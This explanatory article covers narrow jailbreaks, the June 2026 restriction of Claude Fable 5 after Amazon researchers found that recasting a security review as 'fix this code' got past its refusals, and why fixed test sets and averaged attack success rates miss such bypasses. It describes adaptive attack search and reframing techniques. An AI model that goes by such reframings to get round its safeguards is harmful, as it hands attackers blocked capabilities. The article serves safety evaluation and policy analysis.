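# Narrow jailbreaks: why test sets miss them and what they mean for releasing a model

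## What is a narrow jailbreak?

A narrow jailbreak is a prompting method that gets an AI model past its safeguards but works only for a particular wording, setup or task. A jailbreak in general is any prompting method that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Kumari's *Explained* cites a similar definition from Microsoft's threat researchers, who call a jailbreak a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Some writers use "bypass" to mean the same thing. Narrow jailbreaks became a matter of public policy in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow.

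### Capabilities and safeguards

A large language model learns from large amounts of text and code, and picks up skills its developer didn't individually choose. A model trained on enough code to repair programs has also learned much of how to break into them. Removing only the dangerous skills is hard, so developers mostly leave them in the model and put safeguards between them and the user.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. In principle, if someone got around all of those safeguards, Fable 5 could do whatever Mythos 5 does.

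Refusal training is part of what holds the model back. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, typically by showing it many examples paired with the refusals it should give. The model still has the knowledge to answer, but uses it less readily, and this effect can be weaker for requests that look unlike the training examples. Attackers encode or translate requests partly because the requests may then reach the model in a form that its safety training covered less well, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

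A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. It is separate from the model, so a prompt that overcomes the model's refusals still has to get past the classifier. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin.

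Developers add further layers, such as limiting who may use a model and monitoring what users do with it. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, covers measures in the model and in the system around it, along with their known limitations. "Safeguards" here means all these layers together.

### Evaluation sets and attack success rates

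To measure how well safeguards hold, testers usually start with an evaluation set, a fixed list of test prompts whose results they combine into a score. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a typical example, has over 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to draw out harmful answers about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model that refuses everything scores badly for over-refusal. Sets can be much larger. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, that drew on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

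The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. If a tester applies the same jailbreak to 200 forbidden requests and 30 produce harmful answers, the rate is 15%. Either a person or an automated grader decides which answers count as harmful. Scale AI uses a panel of language models with a separate marking guide for each prompt.

Testers use the same term for two different rates, and the difference matters for narrow jailbreaks. The first is the share of requests that a single jailbreak unlocks. The second is averaged over many jailbreaks against one model, and it measures how often attacks of the kind tested succeed. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 jailbreaks on a model, and 999 fail on every request but one succeeds on 90% of them. The model's average is 0.09%, which looks like near-perfect security even though the tester has found a jailbreak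 that works on almost every request.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, which it published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but only a request from the safety margin or sometimes from the ambiguous ground next to it. The core harmful behaviours stay out of reach.
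- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak reaches that core and unlocks some specific harmful behaviour there.
- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours or, as the caption to Anthropic's diagram puts it, an entire class of them.

The scheme separates minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones by harmfulness, and narrow harmful jailbreaks from universal ones by breadth. Calling a jailbreak minor therefore requires deciding which behaviours are harmful, and Anthropic made that decision itself for Fable 5. Its view that every jailbreak of the model reported by the end of June was minor depends on that decision. The terms were also new. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had distinguished only universal from non-universal jailbreaks, and had used "narrow" for any non-universal jailbreak.

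Anthropic does not specify how wide a "wide range" has to be, but Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), explains this threshold by describing such a jailbreak as "not a one-off but a reusable key".

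Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. A jailbreak that succeeded on 60% of requests in all five domains would miss FAR.AI's bar in every domain, though most people would say that it unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. FAR.AI would count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on 80% of cyber requests and on nothing else. It is less clear whether the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) would, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as overriding safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", and the answer depends on how finely one divides the categories. Two testers who each report finding no universal jailbreak may therefore mean different things.

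### Two meanings of "narrow"

Anthropic's categories concern the model's output, and a jailbreak is narrow in the output when it unlocks few behaviours. People also call a jailbreak narrow when few prompts work, for example when it needs one peculiar wording and fails if a few words change. This is narrowness in the input, and a jailbreak can be narrow in one sense without being narrow in the other.

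Suppose a bakery chain runs an assistant that knows its 200 secret recipes and has safeguards to stop it from giving them away. Jailbreaks of this assistant could take four forms.

| | Narrow in the output | Broad in the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow in the input** | One exact limerick about a lighthouse gets the lemon tart recipe. No other poem works, and no other recipe comes out. | The same exact limerick, typed before any request, gets whichever recipe the user names. |
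| **Broad in the input** | Almost any question about allergies gets the lemon tart recipe, but never another one. | Anyone who claims, in any words, to be a new baker gets any recipe. |

The top right-hand cell causes the most confusion. A jailbreak can be universal even if it is one exact text that nobody would find by chance, because "universal" describes only what the text unlocks. To apply FAR.AI's 75% threshold, testers hold the jailbreak fixed, insert one forbidden request after another, and count the successes. The result doesn't show how many other texts would have done the same.

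A jailbreak that is narrow in its input, meaning that few wordings work, is hard to find. If one wording in ten works, a person who tries wordings at random needs ten attempts on average; if one in a million works, the average is a million. Real attackers need fewer attempts because they learn from near misses, but the search still takes time and money, and it gives the developer more chances to notice them. Once somebody publishes a prompt that took months to find, others can copy it in seconds, so the rarity of working prompts no longer slows them down. But the developer can easily recognise a known text. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason, so they built their own versions of the underlying techniques.

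A jailbreak that produces only a narrow range of outputs is of limited use to an attacker whose aim takes several steps. If the attacker needs help with five different tasks and the jailbreak covers one, they must find four more jailbreaks or do the rest unaided. In a later post that sets out a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic says that where harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. It therefore regards narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity.

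The word "typically" in that judgement leaves room for exceptions. Output narrowness limits how many things an attacker can get, but not how harmful the worst of them is. A rival who only wanted the lemon tart has everything he came for, however narrow the jailbreak. The draft scale lets assessors raise a rating when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Its example is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

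Both of the rating schemes proposed in 2026 separate the two properties. Anthropic's draft rates the number of distinct offensive tasks on which a technique works on one axis, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique on another. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum's framework does much the same. It gives a jailbreak zero for scope if it works for only a single action or target, and zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. Ease of discovery is not quite the same as narrowness in the input, since publishing a limerick that works as a jailbreak makes it very easy to obtain but no less narrow.

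The two meanings also help explain Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or, where they were universal, very expensive to produce. It accepted that some cheap jailbreaks would exist if they unlocked little, and that some powerful ones would exist if few people could afford the search. It aimed to prevent jailbreaks that were both powerful and cheap, which are in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

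### Dual use

All of this assumes that we can tell forbidden behaviour from permitted behaviour. This is often difficult in software security because many tasks are dual use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders.

A programmer at an online shop might paste the code of the shop's login page into a model and ask it to look for flaws. The answer shows that the page passes whatever a visitor types to the customer database without checking it, and the programmer fixes the flaw. A thief with the same code could send the same request, receive the same answer and use it to break in. The text of the two exchanges is identical. They differ in who is asking and whether the shop has authorised the work, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check either.

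Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing working attacks on software flaws. They allow much of the "low-risk dual use" and block the rest as a precaution. Benign work, such as debugging, should pass, apart from occasional false alarms.

Looking for flaws in code appears in more than one of these categories. The search is low-risk if other widely available models could also find the flaw; otherwise it is high-risk and Fable 5 should not help. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so the right category for a request may become clear only with the answer. Repairing code raises a similar problem, because a model has to find what is wrong with a program before it can fix it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns,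 Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the jailbreak behind the June restrictions was little more than Amazon's researchers recasting a security exercise as a request to fix code. Techzine was reluctant to call it a jailbreak.

Whether the fix-the-code request counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, and either answer is reasonable. If a jailbreak is any prompt that gets a blocked behaviour out of a model, the request qualifies, however ordinary its wording. If the word implies that the behaviour ought to have been blocked, the answer depends on the developer's policy, which can change. Anthropic has since changed its policy. According to its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor model of September 2026, the new safeguards should block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before but will allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities. A result that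 a tester might have reported as a minor jailbreak in June could therefore be intended behaviour by September.

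## What happened when one jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Two days after Fable 5's public release, the White House heard that a request to fix code could get past the model's safeguards. A day later, the US Commerce Department restricted the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until 1 July 2026. The dates are mostly clear, but it is less clear what the model produced in response to the request, because the report by Amazon's researchers remains unpublished and people who know its contents describe them differently.

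### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' reporting in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

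Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), its researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Their reason for testing it is uncertain. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) treats the question as open.

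On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this account. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

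The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the restriction also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, although the letter had not told it to.

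The legal basis was unusual. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also cited a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used, according to an export control expert in Dawn. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends and receives text but never receives the model. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

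### Negotiation and return, 13 June to 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but two days later Politico wrote that a deal was being worked out.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a short list of approved organisations, and Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reports. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while the heavily guarded public version stayed offline. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could reach the underlying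 model as about the particular jailbreak.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his letter to Anthropic also listed the company's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose any malicious use of these two. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back.

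Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Neither Lutnick's post nor the accounts of his letter show how much the classifier mattered compared with the promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What the Amazon report contained

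The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws themselves.

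Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Anthropic describes the same method but adds that, in one case, the model produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris doesn't mention this, but the two accounts are compatible. One way to test a security repair is to run the attack it is supposed to stop, and a script that does this would also work as an attack on an unrepaired copy of the software. However, neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says that the demonstration was one of the test scripts.

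The accounts also differ on where the flaws came from. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had seen a demonstration involving "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Flaws the researchers planted in new code would not normally count as previously known, so this demonstration may have covered only part of the paper. At that point Anthropic only believed that the report it had read was the basis for the directive. By the end of June it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it stated this without qualification.

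The public record still doesn't include the code, the full prompts, the number of flaws and attempts, or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. Anthropic later reported its own tests of Opus, but no one has published how Mythos and Opus did in the Amazon researchers' runs, which would be the natural comparison for judging what the jailbreak got from Fable 5.

In a statement that Axios and others printed, Amazon's spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share details of such discussions. The spokesperson did not confirm the finding or say how serious Amazon thought it was.

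Moussouris concludes that the technique was not a bypass, because defenders find, repair and test flaws every day. Her description of the paper is valuable because she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. However, Anthropic chose her, and she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She doesn't report running the prompts herself. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, makes the opposing point that an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

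Administration officials describe something much more serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they say Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's more advanced model. Nothing in Moussouris's description supports this. Kahn explains that Mythos stands out because it can find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack on its own, whereas Moussouris describes repairs to known or planted flaws, followed by manual work. The other five companies may have found more than Amazon did, but their findings are not public either.

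### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Officials say they turned to export controls because Anthropic would not cooperate. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

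David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and used to run its AI policy, backed this position under his own name, writing on X that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". His wording implies that Anthropic could have ended the dispute but had not yet acted.

People close to Anthropic reject this account. They say the government had given no earlier sign of concern, the first call included no technical details, and the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reachable. The official who spoke to Fox Business said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

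Officials have good grounds for saying that Anthropic resisted withdrawing Fable 5, though the evidence on fixing the model is different. Anthropic did not withdraw it when officials first asked. According to the timeline from Anthropic's side, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the model stayed up for more than seven hours afterward. During the calls, the company argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

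The claim that Anthropic refused a fix has less support. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded either a fix or a withdrawal, but the source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take the model down. A fix within 90 minutes was unlikely anyway, since the classifier Anthropic eventually built was not ready until late June. A log of the calls might settle who offered what, but neither side has released one.

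### Why did the government act?

The jailbreak was only one of the reasons officials gave. In his letter, Lutnick referred to the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he named no evidence for this. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the letter, notes that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but its sources were unnamed and officials have published nothing to support the suspicion.

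Another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That reason has little to do with what Amazon found, because if government systems were not ready for a model like Mythos, they would have been just as unready without Amazon's report.

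The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, Herrera and Nolan write, citing The Washington Post. Anthropic had upset security officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to the earlier Mythos model. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Amazon report may have affected the directive's timing more than its content.

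The fullest account on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a congressional committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to.

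Kessler's answer leaves the role of the jailbreak uncertain because he did not say whether he meant an evaluation of Amazon's findings or of the model's general abilities. Jassy raised the jailbreak on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any official evaluation of Amazon's findings took about a day. The government could have studied the model's general abilities for longer, because it had worked with Anthropic on testing before the launch.

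CAISI does not appear to have published its own view. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". It does not say when they reached this view, and it reports no test results. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers think highly of the safeguards that were in place on the day Lutnick acted. That would make it less likely that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities, though strong safeguards can still have a gap in one place.

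### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. To support this, it ran the tasks from the Amazon report on less capable models. It says many of them found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also says every model it tested could match Fable 5 on the single exploit demonstration. The eight it names are those three, GPT-5.4, and its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

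If these results are right, the outputs in the report would have given an attacker almost no extra help. Someone who wanted that exploit could have got it from any of the eight models, which all stayed available while Fable 5 was offline. The results also count against the claim that Amazon's researchers had already reached abilities unique to Mythos.

By Anthropic's account, the flaws in the Amazon report were all easy ones that weaker models could also find, so they do not show how far the same request could have gone on harder material. Suppose a program has one flaw that any recent model would spot and another that only Mythos 5 can find, and a tester asks Fable 5 to fix the program. If it repairs only the easy flaw, the request has unlocked nothing special, but if it repairs both, the request has unlocked the ability that the safeguards are meant to block. The second outcome is possible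 in principle because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic has not published a test on harder flaws.

Readers also can't check the published comparison, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model got, whether the prompts were the same, or whether testers who already knew the answers pointed the models towards the right lines of code. It doesn't separate the catalogued flaws from the planted ones either. Success on the planted flaws would be better evidence, because a model may recognise a catalogued flaw from its training data but has to find a newly planted one for itself.

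No independent researcher appears to have published a repeat of the comparison, and nobody could repeat it exactly without the code. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the about 100 security professionals who signed the open letter against the controls made the same claim about GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi. But Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read the paper. Their claim rests on their own work with these models, which makes Anthropic's results plausible but doesn't confirm them. Moussouris had read the paper, and she writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models "would find the same bugs", but she doesn't report a test.

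Anthropic put the argument about weaker models to officials on 12 June, but it did not persuade them. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger lies in what the underlying model can do, so any way past its safeguards is a warning, even if the first outputs are trivial. Anthropic's comparison covers only those outputs. Answering the officials' concern would require trying the same request on flaws that weaker models cannot find.

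## Why do test sets miss a jailbreak that depends on one prompt?

In the Amazon researchers' tests, changing a few words got Fable 5 to answer a prompt it had refused. The model would have passed an evaluation that contained only the refused wording. Any fixed test set can miss a jailbreak this way, because it estimates how often a model fails on prompts like the ones it contains, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

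### The average and the worst case

Call a prompt x, and let s(x) equal 1 if the prompt gets a harmful answer from the model and 0 if it doesn't. Testers take their prompts from some source, such as a team of expert writers or a collection of published jailbreaks. Let D(x) be the probability that this source produces x. A test set then estimates the average

A = Σ D(x) · s(x)

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. In words, A is the share of prompts from the testers' source that get a harmful answer. The attack success rate on a sample of prompts estimates A in the way that a poll of 1,000 voters estimates support in the whole electorate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat attack success rates as estimates of this kind. They argue that many published comparisons are unsound because the testers never pin down what they are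 estimating.

An attacker's chances depend on something else. Suppose an attacker can afford k attempts and tries the prompts a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, choosing each one after reading the answers to the earlier ones. The quantity that matters is then

F(k) = P( s(a₁) = 1 or s(a₂) = 1 or … or s(aₖ) = 1 )

F(k) is the probability that at least one of the attacker's k attempts works. It is zero for every k if no working prompt exists, and otherwise it depends on how well the attacker searches. The formula doesn't include the testers' source D, so A can be almost zero while F(k) is almost 1. For example, the bakery assistant gives up any recipe after one exact limerick. Testers who write 1,000 requests of their own will almost certainly never type that limerick, so they will report a success rate of zero, but a rival who has seen it on a forum can use it on the first attempt, which makes F(1) equal to 1.

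Treating s(x) as either 0 or 1 is a simplification, since most models answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where p is 1% and k is 392, which makes the chance 98%. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had sent the same model the same kind of requests once each and reported 31%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a test that sends each prompt once can record a refusal where a user who kept trying would eventually get an answer.

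### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from the source and none of them works. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 trials with no harmful answers. If users then sent a million prompts of the same kind, as many as 3,000 could get harmful answers.

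The bound is even weaker when the trials are not independent, as is often the case. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, were nearly identical to another one by a strict measure of similarity. After merging duplicates under a slightly looser measure, they had 207 left. If near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, a test in which none of the 520 requests succeeds is equivalent to closer to 207 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to about 1.4%.

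Even a genuine 0.3% bound leaves a lot of room when there are many possible prompts. Imagine a space of 100 million prompts, from which a tester draws 1,000 at random. The chance of finding a working prompt depends on how many there are:

| Working prompts among 100 million | Chance that 1,000 random draws include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

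If only one prompt works, the tester will almost certainly find nothing and report a rate of zero. That is an excellent estimate of A, whose true value is one in 100 million, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know whether the model can be broken. The tester has a 95% chance of finding at least one working prompt only when about 300,000 prompts work. This is the rule of three again, since 300,000 in 100 million is 0.3%.

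Even a hundred million test prompts are a small fraction of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a tester could try.

### Attackers do not draw at random

Attackers don't pick prompts blindly, so the size of the prompt space protects a model less than it would against random search. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to them because it limits the failure rate only on prompts from the testers' source, and attackers use their own. An attacker who uses the model's responses to guide the search may quickly find a jailbreak that 1,000 random prompts missed.

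An adaptive attacker tries some prompts, sees which ones came closest to working, revises those and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fixed lists of attacks, using 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences were built mainly to stop jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the best adaptive attack reached 98% against one and 100% against the other.

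The other ten deal with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. This differs from jailbreaking, but it allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of test. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without added defences. An automated search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically after about 58 queries.

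These results show that a determined search could find working prompts, but not how hard that search would be for an ordinary attacker, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and often details of the defence. The difficulty matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic aimed to make powerful jailbreaks difficult rather than impossible. The 12 defences also didn't include Fable 5's safeguards.

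*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* found that fixed transformations of harmful requests succeeded in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5 and 0.17% on Opus 4.8, while adaptive search succeeded on 5.02% and 8.52% of requests, respectively. The gap between the two methods is more informative than the rates themselves, because the study did not account for the filters that surround the models in normal use and nobody checked the automated verdicts by hand at scale.

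Part of that gap comes from the number of tries, because the adaptive search could send several versions of a request, while each fixed attempt was a single prompt. A rough correction is to count all six fixed transformations of a request together. The study applied them to each of its 7,826 requests and got 17 confirmed successes against Fable 5, so together they unlocked at most 17 requests, or 0.2%. For Opus 4.8, they unlocked at most 80, or 1%. Adaptive search still unlocked at least 23 times as many requests on Fable 5 (393) and 8 times as many on Opus 4.8 (667).

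Some researchers now report only results from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this in its tests of combined defences, with one exception, which it marks, where the budget was too small for an adaptive attack.

Automated search can also miss attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. In the 29 prompt injection scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favored the people, because many of them took part and the search ran only once per scenario. Still, a developer who relied on those runs would have missed that nine of the scenarios could be broken.

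### Sorting prompts by type of harm

Most evaluation sets organise their prompts by the harm that an answer could cause. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a carefully built example from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The set has 264 basic requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, privacy violations and hate. Testers send each request to a model unchanged, then again after applying known jailbreak techniques. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe answers was about 11% for the unchanged requests and about 19% with the jailbreak techniques.

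Sorting requests by hazard ensures that no major type of harm goes untested, and it shows developers where a model is weak. It also makes the sample more informative if requests within a hazard tend to succeed or fail together. Pollsters sample each region separately for a similar reason, because neighbours often vote alike. But when a jailbreak depends on wording, two requests for the same thing can get opposite results. The hazard label does not help predict which will work, so adding a twelfth hazard would not help find the jailbreak.

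The MLCommons benchmark partly allows for this by classifying attacks separately from harms. It sorts 17 attack mechanisms into eight categories and includes at least one from each. But each combination of hazard and mechanism covers a huge number of possible wordings, and the benchmark tries only a few. If one mechanism produced no failures on the 24 requests for a hazard, the failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, even for wordings from the same source. Maple and colleagues claim to cover the categories but state that they do not cover every variant, and they leave out attacks that unfold over several messages.

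Fable 5 shows that a category can look secure even when a closely related request works. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, the two attack methods in the main comparison had no confirmed successes against Fable 5 in the subcategory for developing exploits. Yet Anthropic says the Amazon researchers obtained one exploit demonstration, which it considers trivial, after asking the model to fix some code. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, but both results could have occurred with the same safeguards, because the study's requests stated a harmful goal and the Amazon request did not.

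### Averages that hide a success

Sometimes the test set does contain a working prompt, but its success barely changes the average, as in the earlier example of one successful jailbreak among 1,000. The same can happen within a single jailbreak technique, because many techniques have settings, such as how many examples to include in the prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one technique in 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average success rate was 2.69%, but the best single setting reached 17%, and 43 of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one setting. Against Mistral 7B, another small model, the average was about 16%, but every request succeeded in at least one setting. Large commercial models may behave differently, but an average can understate the risk for them too,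 because an attacker can try all 36 settings and keep whatever works.

Averaging over types of harm also hides where a model is weak. In the main comparison in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, the success rate against Fable 5 was 2.72% overall but 21.7% for misinformation. Against its successor, Fable 5.1, the rate was 8.19% overall and 45.6% for psychological manipulation.

Reporting only the average is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the tester already has the successful prompt in the logs and only needs to report individual successes as well. This doesn't help if the prompt was never in the test set.

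### Requests that look harmless

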